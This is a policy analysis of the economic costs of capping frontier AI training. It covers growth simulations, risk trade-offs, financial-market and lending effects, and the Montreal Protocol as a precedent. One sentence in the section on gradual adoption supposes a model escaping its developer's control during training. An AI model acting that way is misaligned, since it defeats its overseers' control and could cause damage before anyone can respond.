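For RAND, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares an economy that uses AI only as an assistive tool with one that lets it work autonomously. In the tool economy, AI helps human researchers find ideas faster, but people still do all the work, so population growth limits economic growth. In the agent economy, the labour supply is

human workers + ω × AI agents,

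where ω is the number of workers one agent can replace, between 1 and 10. The number of agents rises with the amount of computing hardware, so a company can expand its workforce by buying chips. Agents also work as researchers, and their discoveries make all other labour more productive, although new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, each with different values for the quantities he was unsure about. The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of hardware can run and what share of GDP is spent on that hardware.

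| Scenario | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The agent economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than the tool economy on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. RAND's summaries give different figures for the resulting gap in 2045. One puts the agent economy at "nearly four times" the size of the tool economy, and another puts it at three times. The detailed results give a mean of 3.55 times the size of the tool economy and 3.68 times the size of the economy without AI.

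A few simulations with explosive growth pull those averages up. Compounding the median growth rates over twenty years gives

1.046^20 / 1.02^20 = 1.65,

so in a more typical case the agent economy ends up about two thirds larger than the tool economy. In about 2% of simulations it even grows slightly more slowly.

Sytsma assumes that developers have made agents that are safe and do what people intend. He also leaves out unemployment, political resistance and other costs of the transition. His results are therefore an estimate of what people could gain if everything went well, not of what society should expect from developing agents as fast as possible.

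Restricting AI to tools also differs from capping training. In the tool economy, developers can keep training better models, but those models can only assist people. Under a cap, developers can't train larger models, but customers can let existing ones work on their own. In Sytsma's equations, each agent's productivity stays fixed during a simulation, and much of the growth comes from running more copies.

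The growth lost to a cap would then depend on when it began. If models could already replace most workers, companies could keep adding agents by buying chips, and the cap might reduce growth only a little. If models still fell short, a cap could keep the economy close to the tool path, or slightly below it because the tools would stop improving too. The 3.8-point difference is therefore not an estimate of how much growth a cap would prevent.

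### What the estimates imply for a cap

If AI raises GDP by a fraction G over some period, and a share d of that gain requires new frontier runs, a cap in force throughout the period reduces GDP by

d × G / (1 + G).

The table applies this formula to the estimates. For Sytsma, G is the agent economy's lead over the tool economy.

| Estimate | Gain from AI | Period | Loss if d = 10% | Loss if d = 50% | Loss if d = 90% |
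|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, upper figure | 1.6% | 10 years | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Wachter and Wachter, no further boom | 5.4% | To 2030 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| Wachter and Wachter, one further boom | 19.7% | To 2030 | 1.6% | 8.2% | 14.8% |
| Wachter and Wachter, two further booms | 58.2% | To 2030 | 3.7% | 18.4% | 33.1% |
| Sytsma, median growth rates | 65% | 20 years | 4% | 20% | 36% |
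| Sytsma, mean GDP | 255% | 20 years | 7% | 36% | 65% |

The two unknowns probably rise together. The lowest estimates concern help with tasks that existing models can already do, while the highest require AI to replace most workers and researchers, which may take much better models. The realistic range is therefore closer to the diagonal of the table, from a fraction of a percent at the top left to more than half of GDP at the bottom right. The loss from a cap should look small to someone who expects little from AI and very large to someone who expects explosive growth.

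### How much value do existing models still hold?

Businesses may be able to get much more out of the models they already have. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% across various occupations and tasks, yet his tool scenario adds only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. He also cites Nygaard, Welburn and Nergui (2025) on how unevenly businesses have adopted AI. For example, if a fifth of the economy used AI and produced 5% more as a result, GDP would be 1% higher. If the rest adopted the same models with the same success, the gain would rise to 5% without any new training.

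But businesses that haven't yet adopted AI may have work less suited to it, or may be waiting for a model they can trust with that work. In that case, their adoption depends on new training.

Even companies that use AI heavily may turn only part of its output into finished products. A programmer who writes code three times as fast won't release three times as much software if colleagues still have to review it, test it and decide what to build next. Anthropic's estimates show a similar gap between gains in staff productivity and in overall progress. A company might close this gap by reorganising its work around the models it has. But if it instead needs a model that can review and test software reliably, the gap is evidence of high training dependence.

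Existing models should also get cheaper to run. Sytsma assumes that the price of computing hardware falls 15% a year, or more than half in five years. He also cites an Epoch AI finding that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the price would fall to a quarter in five years. Tasks that are too expensive to automate today could then become worth automating with the same model.

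A cap could prevent some of these savings. The MIRI draft restricts the development of better chips, which would slow the fall in hardware prices. Other savings come from cheaper new models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers could still train small, cheap models, but only below the cap's FLOP limit.

Without a frontier run, companies could also write better software around a model or serve it more efficiently. Researchers could measure training dependence directly by comparing companies that keep the same model for several years with similar companies that upgrade. If the companies with the old model kept up, training dependence would be low.

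### The argument over delay

Critics compare pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was then one technology among many, but much later progress in other fields depended on it. AI that can do human work might eventually produce most economic growth, so people who say they support all technology except AI could be giving up most of what technology has to offer. The argument strengthens as AI's share of the economy grows. In Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, that share is between 8% and 39% after 2030.

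The comparison fits a ban on AI better than a cap on training. A cap would be closer to a rule in 1880 that banned building larger generators but let people wire factories and invent appliances. That rule would still have eventually caused large economic losses, because the generators of 1880 could not have powered a modern economy.

Some opponents of the electricity argument expect growth above 5% a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, because engineers would keep adapting it to robots and other uses. Critics of a pause doubt this. Training robots takes a lot of computing power, partly because many practise in simulations, so a limit on chips would slow that work too. The loss would therefore depend on whether a rule covered general-purpose robots.

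Supporters of delay also argue that lost years of growth, unlike extinction, are recoverable. Developers could make up more of the lost time if the cap didn't also limit chip production, because they would have more spare computing power after the pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer whose computing power quadruples every year. If it starts a year late, it can follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it used half anyway, its research would begin at twice the original speed. That would recover some of the growth, but it would also bring new dangers sooner and leave people less time to respond.

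Sytsma estimates the value of agents being able to multiply on their own one year earlier. His median estimate is about 60% of one year's GDP, or about 5% for each month, with a 90% range of 20% to 380% for the full year. The estimate again assumes that the agents are safe, so it doesn't apply to a year gained by skipping the research that would make them safe.

### Weighing growth against catastrophe

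Whether the growth is worth the risk depends partly on how much people value becoming richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In one of his examples, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, AI has a 1% chance of ending the world each year. Over 40 years, that is about a one in three chance (1 − 0.99^40).

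Jones finds that people would accept this risk for a 50-fold rise in consumption if their wellbeing rose with the logarithm of consumption, meaning that each doubling added the same amount. If the risk doubled, these people would choose never to run the AI, according to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. People with a risk aversion of 2 or more are much more cautious, because further consumption soon adds very little to their wellbeing.

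A simplified, one-off gamble shows how large the difference can be. Let death have a value of 0 and life at today's consumption a value of 6, a figure chosen only for illustration. On the logarithmic scale, a 50-fold rise in consumption increases the value of life to 6 + ln 50, or 9.9, so a person would accept a risk of death of up to 1 − 6 / 9.9, or 39%. With a risk aversion of 2, the value is

7 − 1 / c,

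where c is consumption relative to today. It can never exceed 7, however rich the person becomes, so even infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 1 − 6 / 7, or 14%.

The acceptable risk also depends on the size of the gain. If AI raised consumption by only 1.6%, Acemoglu's upper figure for GDP, the person with logarithmic preferences would accept a risk of less than 0.3%. So if AI would add little growth, a cap sacrifices less and people have less reason to accept any danger. But someone who expects AI to add so little may also doubt that it could cause a catastrophe.

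Jones warns that entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, so they might take gambles that most of the people affected would refuse.

Sytsma estimates that safety benefits would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP to justify giving up agents until 2045, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. A more cautious planner requires a smaller benefit, because much of the gain from agents comes from a few simulations with extreme growth, and a cautious planner gives those less weight. If a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 50 years of GDP, reducing its probability by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay. When Sytsma also counts losses after 2045, the required benefit rises to 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

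A delay improves safety only if researchers use the time well. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. A regulator limits the monthly risk of catastrophe and allows each new capability to be delayed by at most a year. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule.

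In the strictest version, safety research takes a full year, and customers receive no service until development is complete in month 30. They lose all the value of AI services in the first two years but only 13% over five years, because the services are worth far more in the later years. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only as productive as the plan requires. If the regulator can be confident that safety research is more productive, seven and a half months of it are enough, and customers lose about half the value over the first two years and 4.1% over five.

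Gan's main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, so the percentages illustrate the trade-off and are not predictions. His timeline starts only when AI can fully automate software engineering. In his model, a pause would increase the danger if safety research achieved nothing, because existing AI systems would remain in use for longer.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly society should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. According to Sytsma's summary, they find that gradual adoption can be best because it gives people time to learn about the risks.

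For example, suppose a technology has a 90% chance of a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of a loss of 100. Adopting it everywhere at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. If society first tries it in a tenth of the economy and stops if it proves harmful, the possible loss falls to 10 and the expected value rises to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

This reasoning supports introducing AI gradually more than it supports capping training, because a cap would still let businesses adopt existing models as fast as they liked. It also holds only if a trial can contain the damage. If a diagnostic system fails in one hospital, other hospitals can learn from the failure, but a model that escapes its developer's control during training may do damage before anyone has adopted it.

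## What would happen to investment and financial markets?

A training cap's effect on growth would build up over years, but financial markets could react the day governments announced the cap. Investors pay for the profits they expect a company to earn far into the future, and AI companies will earn some of those profits only if they train better models. A ban on a handful of future training runs could therefore lower share prices at once. Lower share prices could then affect construction, household spending and bank lending before customers noticed any difference in the AI they use.

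### What investors are paying for

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend about $700 billion in 2026, mainly on data centres, according to Senate testimony by West (2026). In *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Jared Bernstein estimates that the AI industry would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion in revenue to justify the roughly $6 trillion that companies plan to spend through 2030. He puts its current revenue at a little under $300 billion.

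Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, adds in the same conversation that even a small chance of Anthropic "taking over everything in the world" could justify its valuation. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of becoming worth $40 trillion and a 95% chance of being worth $0.5 trillion. Its expected value, in trillions of dollars, is

0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 2.475.

If a cap rules out the first outcome, the company is worth $0.5 trillion, or 80% less, even though the most likely result hasn't changed. Furman also thinks that as models improve, older ones become good enough for most purposes. If he is right on both points, shareholders could lose most of their investment under a cap, with little effect on most customers.

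A cap that limited every competitor might also save investors money. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, models how competition can lead companies to overinvest, a risk that Wachter and Wachter also note. Fortune reports that the BIS found this competition reduces the sector's total gain after investment costs and could make it negative. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion. If each spends $30 billion, they keep $40 billion between them. If each spends $60 billion, they lose $20 billion between them, and neither is more likely to win the market. But this argument applies only to spending that wins customers from a rival. If better models enlarge the market, a cap also eliminates that extra value.

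### How much AI investment adds to US growth

Economists disagree about how much the US economy already depends on this spending. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Power Most Of US GDP Growth In 2025* reports an early calculation by Furman. Rubinton and Patro (2026) made another for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* compares these with later, lower figures. The table also includes an estimate by the consultancy Capital Economics, reported in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Two more estimates, from November 2026, come from sofokleous10.gr's *What if the AI bubble bursts?* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*.

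| Estimate by | Period | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth |
| Rubinton and Patro | First nine months of 2025 | 39% of growth |
| Capital Economics | 2025 | About 0.3 percentage points |
| Joseph Politano, economic analyst | 2025 | About 0.2 points of 2.2% growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | "Basically zero" |
| Barclays | Year to November 2026 | 25% of growth |
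| Furman | The boom, as of November 2026 | 0.6 to 0.7 points |

Much of the disagreement is about imports. GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it as

consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

When a US company buys $3 billion worth of Taiwanese chips, investment and imports both rise by $3 billion, so US GDP stays the same. Furman estimates that imports make up about 75% of data-centre investment. At that share, building a $4 billion data centre would add only about $1 billion to US GDP. The services it sells later count towards GDP separately.

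Deducting imports also shrinks the whole boom's addition to GDP. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $412 billion in 2025. The Spokesman-Review reports that five leading technology companies expected to spend $700 billion in 2026. The increase of $288 billion equals about 0.9% of a $31 trillion economy, but only 0.2% after deducting imports. Capital Economics' estimate is close to that, and is about the same for 2026 as for 2025.

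Growth also depends on the change in spending rather than its level. If the five companies spent $700 billion again in 2027, that spending would add nothing to growth. If they spent nothing, the economy would directly lose the quarter of that sum that is domestic, which is $175 billion, or about 0.6% of GDP.

The highest estimates have other weaknesses. Rubinton and Patro counted some software, computers and research unrelated to AI, and Rubinton says 39% is probably the maximum. Furman's 92% is a share of very weak growth. Rubinton says companies rushed to import goods in early 2025 before new tariffs, which distorted the growth figures and probably made AI look more important than it was.

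According to CBS News, Federal Reserve researchers estimated that AI-related investment accounted for roughly 20% of US GDP over a year. That would be more than $6 trillion. In the Federal Reserve's own data, the five companies' capital spending in 2025 was 1.31% of GDP, so the 20% is probably a share of GDP growth, which would fit the other estimates.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School goes much further, saying in IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres* that "we'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers." Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* summarises his latest projection, that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of US GDP a year. That figure measures total spending, including imports. Taking even 0.7 points away from 2025's growth of 2.2% would not have produced a recession. His claim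 could still be right if an end to the boom also hurt consumers and lenders. But interest rates and energy costs would have been lower without the boom, which Furman thinks might have helped other parts of the economy.

### If companies stopped building

In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal asked economists what an AI bust would do to the US economy. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes the newspaper's answer that the country would take "a painful hit", though the size of the hit is disputed. Furman told the newspaper that a 30% fall in share valuations and a complete stop to data-centre construction would not be enough to cause a recession. Sky News Arabia's account of the same report adds that he was speaking of these two shocks by themselves.

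Much of his confidence comes from the role of imports, because when a US company cancels an order for foreign chips, the lost output is mostly another country's. Barclays estimates that data-centre construction, excluding chips, added about 0.5 percentage points to US growth over the past year, according to 聯合新聞網's *專家：AI若崩 傷害超過網路泡沫*. If construction stopped, Taiwan could fall into recession even if the United States did not, so an agreement between the United States and China could do its greatest short-term damage to Taiwan.

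Paul Krugman disagrees with Furman, arguing in *After the Bubble Bursts* that the end of an AI bubble would "almost surely" cause a recession. He also argues that unemployment would stay high for several years. Furman fears that companies would use a recession to make AI-related layoffs permanent.

Unless it also restricted chip production, a training cap would probably reduce construction by less than the complete stop Furman considers, because companies would still need data centres for inference. Some of the lost construction might never have happened anyway. Krugman (2026), in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, predicts that public hostility and a shortage of finance will force companies to postpone or cancel many of their projects.

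### How falling shares reach household spending

Shares make up about 35% of US households' net wealth, compared with 26% at the height of the internet bubble around 2000. People who feel richer spend more, so rising AI shares have supported restaurants, car dealers and other businesses unrelated to AI. Capital Economics estimates that this wealth effect is adding about 0.5 points to growth in 2026. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by 20%, the effect would instead subtract 0.5 points. That one-point swing is larger than most estimates of how much AI investment itself adds to growth.

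Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, reaches a similar answer in a separate calculation, using the standard estimate that people cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. A $10 trillion loss would then reduce consumption by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, values the US stock market at around $80 trillion, so a 20% fall would erase $16 trillion and cut consumption by about 1% of GDP. The true figure may be lower, since foreigners own some of those shares.

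Most of the direct losses would fall on rich households, because the wealthiest 10% own about 88% of stocks and mutual funds (Carbonaro, 2026, *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners*). But their spending supports other people's jobs, so the losses would spread to other households.

Stock market losses take time to affect the rest of the economy. Between October 6 and November 20, 2026, the S&P 500 fell nearly 12% and Nvidia 47.5%. Bomey (2026), in *The economy is hot, but stocks are not*, contrasts the falling market with economic growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but that quarter ended before the sell-off began, so the figure can't show its effect. The Atlanta Fed's estimate that rapid growth was continuing in the fourth quarter is better evidence, but it is still early. Oxford Economics finds that household spending typically takes five quarters to adjust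 fully to a change in wealth, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust*.

### How a cap could reach lenders

Losses do more damage when companies have borrowed to invest. Morgan Stanley expected the largest cloud companies to borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Marcus's *Some disconcerting facts about AI and banking that may have profound consequences*.

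Meta's Hyperion data centre, for example, is owned by a separate company that has borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion, according to 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. A 10% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the owners' stake. The project's income is about 1.15 times its debt payments, so a 13% drop in income would leave it unable to pay in full. Meta rents the site through five four-year leases. It could decline to renew if it no longer needed the capacity, but it would then have to make a payment under a guarantee of the site's remaining value. A cap might therefore hurt Hyperion's lenders only years later, and Meta would bear part of the loss.

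Similar arrangements have raised about $1.4 trillion of debt, and banks hold roughly half of it. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that if the AI market collapsed now, losses on data-centre loans would be about $50 billion. If it collapsed in about two years and borrowing had grown as expected, the losses could reach $2 trillion. On these figures, a cap could do much more financial damage if governments waited until 2028 to adopt it. However, his estimates assume that the whole market collapses, and under a cap data centres could still earn money from inference.

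Lenders might also stop lending to sound businesses if they could not tell who would bear the losses. Jeremy Stein, a Harvard economist and former Federal Reserve governor, thinks a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis is unlikely but a worse blow than the dot-com crash is possible. The government also has less room to borrow for a rescue than it had just before the 2008 crisis, when investors held federal debt worth about 35% of GDP. They now hold more than 100%.

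### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

Most of these forecasts concern disappointed investors, not a law against training. In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, who writes the investment blog Bayesian Investor, modelled the effect of a deliberate pause on share prices. He wanted to protect his own investments and to predict how much political opposition a pause would meet. His main assumptions are:

- An international agency imposes drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028. They apply to data centres above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI released in 2026.
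- The limits cut spending on training by 90%, slow AI progress fivefold and slow other high-performance computing by 15%.
- Cheaper computing power increases demand for inference, and robotics continues almost unaffected.
- Training dependence is 50%.
- After the pause, regulation holds progress to half its unrestricted rate.
- Without a pause, investors would expect annual GDP growth to rise to 30% by 2040.
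- Interest rates in 2029 are about 7% with a pause and 11% without one.
- Investors are mostly rational, though they briefly overreact, and share prices before the pause are not a bubble.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
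| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Whole S&P 500 | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

The immediate loss of wealth is about $20 trillion. At Bivens' rate of two cents less spending for each dollar of wealth lost, consumption would fall by up to $400 billion, or 1.3% of GDP. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard expects only a mild US downturn from an AI bust that destroyed the same amount of wealth, although he warns that indirect effects could make it worse.

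The length of the pause barely changes McCluskey's result, because it depends more on lasting regulation than on the pause itself. The S&P 500 falls by 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. In his revenue forecasts, AI companies lose about $1.8 trillion during a two-year pause, but more than $540 trillion from 2030 to 2040, when regulation continues to slow them.

McCluskey's program calculates an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion, which is impossible because investors can't lose more than their shares are worth. His four AI sectors are worth only $37 trillion, and the whole index $72 trillion. The figure is 7.5 times the present value of the lost revenue, $111.93 trillion, so he seems to have multiplied that revenue by a ratio of share price to sales. Such a ratio normally applies to a single year's sales because it already allows for sales in later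 years, so applying it to the total for many years counts future sales repeatedly. If companies kept a fifth of their revenue as profit, the lost revenue would reduce their value by about $22 trillion. This is close to the $20 trillion in the table but doesn't confirm it, since both numbers are based on the same revenue forecasts.

McCluskey also tested other assumptions. The index falls 18.9% if training dependence is low and AI is one important technology among several, and 35.9% if training dependence is high and AI is the main source of growth. This range understates the uncertainty because every version assumes that investors start out expecting explosive growth. If investors in 2027 expect much less from AI, a pause will lower share prices less.

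An informal model like this can show which assumptions matter and which companies have most to lose, and readers can check its published assumptions for mistakes. It can't reliably estimate how far share prices would fall. The sell-off of autumn 2026 offers some support for its ranking of companies. Nvidia lost nearly half its value, Meta and Alphabet about a quarter, and the S&P 500 about an eighth. But IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* links the later part of that fall to Nvidia's leadership, tariffs, inflation, possible export controls and doubts about data-centre spending, so the sell-off was not a test of a training cap.

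Share prices could also fall before any cap existed, because investors would sell as soon as they thought one was likely. McCluskey saw a real chance that a debate over a pause would affect AI shares within a year, and was already selling 1% to 2% of his AI shares each week.

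## How did the Montreal Protocol, a narrow treaty, reshape a large industry?

No treaty has yet capped AI training, so forecasts of what a cap would cost rest on models and assumptions. Governments did ban a widely used technology through the Montreal Protocol. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed it to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The treaty limited only eight chemicals, but companies that made refrigerators, insulation, spray cans and circuit boards had to change their products or methods. It now has 198 parties, and scientists expect ozone over much of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

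### Eight chemicals and the products that used them

The original protocol lists five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and three halons (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). CFCs were cheap and non-toxic. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how their use spread from refrigeration to aerosol sprays, insulating foam and metal cleaning in the electronics industry. Hospitals also used them in sterilising equipment, and halons went into fire extinguishers.

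The products that relied on CFCs were worth far more than the chemicals. In 1975 a spokesman for DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, estimated that industries directly connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. CFCs themselves were a business worth roughly $1 billion a year worldwide.

The treaty limits the chemicals in bulk and leaves out any amount already inside a finished product. Governments therefore had to watch a small number of chemical plants and importers, while thousands of manufacturers simply found that CFCs were becoming scarcer and more expensive. To measure a country's production, officials multiply the tonnes of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential and add up the results:

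level = (tonnes of A × potential of A) + (tonnes of B × potential of B) + …

CFC-11 and CFC-12 have an ozone-depletion potential of 1.0, and CFC-113, the electronics solvent, has 0.8. A country that cut its production of CFC-113 by 100 tonnes could therefore make 80 more tonnes of CFC-12 without raising its weighted total. This let each country cut first where cutting was cheapest. CFCs and halons had separate limits, so a country could not make more of one group by making less of the other.

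### How the limits tightened

Industrial countries had to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. They only had to freeze halons, from about 1992. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a country couldn't meet its limit by closing its own factories and buying from abroad.

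The treaty also made it easy to tighten its limits. From 1990, expert panels had to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. After a review, the parties could deepen the cuts by a two-thirds vote, if the majority accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision bound every party, including those that voted against it. Adding new chemicals to the list required a separate amendment.

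Governments used these powers almost at once. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and they later brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries. They also added more chemicals. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* now has articles on carbon tetrachloride, the pesticide methyl bromide and two families of CFC substitutes, HCFCs and HFCs. HCFCs still damage ozone, though much less than CFCs. HFCs do not, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too. The treaty, which was narrow in 1987, therefore came to regulate many of the substitutes that companies had adopted to comply with it.

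### Trade bans and help for developing countries

A country that stayed outside the treaty might have hoped to take over the CFC business of those inside. To prevent this, the treaty required parties to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of its entry into force. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and later ban imports of those products from non-parties. From 1993, a party's exports to non-parties counted as part of its own consumption. A party with a limit of 100 tonnes that sold 20 to a non-party had only 80 left for its own customers.

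These rules became more effective as more countries joined, because countries outside the treaty had fewer places to buy and sell. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications covering two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, so no small group of countries had to bear the cost alone. UNEP's *Article 4* shows that the parties extended the import bans to several groups of chemicals added later. A non-party that followed the treaty's limits and reported its data could obtain an exemption, which made the bans harder to criticise as simply protecting the parties' own producers.

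Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could delay each step by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. For a country of a billion people, the ceiling was 300,000 tonnes a year, so the treaty could fail if large developing countries expanded production. Their governments pointed out that industrial countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs and had caused the problem. In London, the industrial countries agreed to pay into a fund to help developing countries make the change. They also promised access to the new technology but, as Maxwell and Briscoe note, refused to make licensing compulsory, which protected DuPont and the other large producers.

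Exemptions covered essential uses that had no acceptable substitute. Asthma inhalers could still use CFC propellant, and submarines and aircraft could still carry halon fire extinguishers.

### What governments expected to pay

President Reagan's administration was generally unsympathetic to wider CFC regulation, but its economists saw a strong case for the treaty. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a May 1987 memo from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 990,000 deaths. Later that month, talking points in the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) set the goal of a policy whose benefits outweighed its costs, and called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous".

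The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a much fuller calculation the following year. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compared seven options with a future with no limits on CFCs. The table gives its estimates for the United States up to 2075, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Option | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFCs | 3,314 | 7 |
| 20% cut in CFCs | 3,396 | 12 |
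| 50% cut in CFCs | 3,488 | 13 |
| 80% cut in CFCs | 3,553 | 22 |
| 50% cut and halon freeze, as in the treaty | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same, with an 80% cut in the United States | 3,589 | 24 |
| The treaty's cuts, made by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |

On these figures, the treaty's benefits were about 170 times its costs. Nearly all the benefits came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected that without controls, ozone would fall by half or more by the end of the 21st century, and about 3.7 million more Americans born before 2075 would die of skin cancer. It valued each life at $3 million and discounted future costs and benefits by 2% a year. The result depends heavily on that rate, because most of the deaths lay far in the future. At 6%, the benefits from avoided cancer deaths were still about twelve times the costs.

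The cost estimates in the table assume that companies adopted new methods quickly. If they were slow, the most demanding option would cost $65 billion instead of $24 billion, and the benefits would still be 55 times the cost. The treaty's $21 billion cost comes to about half a billion dollars a year when spread evenly up to 2075 at EPA's discount rate.

DuPont's figure of $8 billion a year is so much larger because it measures the value of all the business connected with CFCs, most of which would continue if companies found another way to cool food or clean circuit boards. The cost of a ban is the difference between what people can do with the banned product and what they can do with the best alternative.

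### How substitutes lowered the cost

EPA's forecast is hard to check against the result, because it was for a 50 percent cut in CFCs and governments later banned them completely. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992), written while the phase-out was still under way, forecast that a complete phase-out would cost about $2 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion worldwide. It assumed that HCFCs would cost twice as much as CFCs and HFCs three times as much, whereas the industry had earlier projected that substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12.

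Evidence from individual industries suggests that costs were closer to EPA's lower estimates than its higher ones. Maxwell and Briscoe report that demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell even faster than DuPont had expected, especially in aerosols and foam. Customers switched despite the higher price of substitutes because the chemical made up only a small part of most products' cost.

The National Academies put the price of CFCs at $2,250 a tonne. If a refrigerator contained one kilogram and sold for $600, its CFCs would have cost $2.25. A substitute at ten times the price would have added only about $20, or 3%, to the price of the refrigerator. Redesigning compressors and other parts cost more, but manufacturers could do much of that work when they introduced new models anyway.

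Many companies did not need a substitute chemical. Makers of circuit boards switched to water-based cleaning, or changed their process so the boards no longer needed cleaning. An environmental manager at one electronics company said that "the writing was on the wall" and the industry preferred to move at its own pace. The EPA had foreseen that saving and recycling CFCs would often be cheaper than replacing them. It calculated that quick action by a few important users, including hospitals, the electronics industry and garages that serviced car air conditioners, would cut the cost up to 2000 from $2.9 billion to $1.1 billion, even if everyone else was slow.

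These savings do not account for all later costs. Some companies that had switched to HFCs had to switch again when HFCs were phased down, and EPA had listed unknown environmental hazards of the new chemicals among the costs it could not measure.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont had opposed limits on CFCs since 1974, when two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but argued that the science was too uncertain for the government to act. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, quotes the company's chairman as calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975.

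The campaign against aerosols in the 1970s hurt DuPont. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans, other consumer brands followed, and the US government then banned most aerosol uses. European governments did not do the same, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. They were left with too much capacity, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont's chemists had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but the company stopped funding the work because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were still on sale.

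In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists began a review and found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. Strict US regulation was also becoming more likely. NRDC, an environmental group that had sued EPA over CFCs, writes in *Clean Air Warrior* that the Reagan administration knew US companies would be at a disadvantage if they alone had to stop using them. In September 1986, DuPont announced its support for an international limit.

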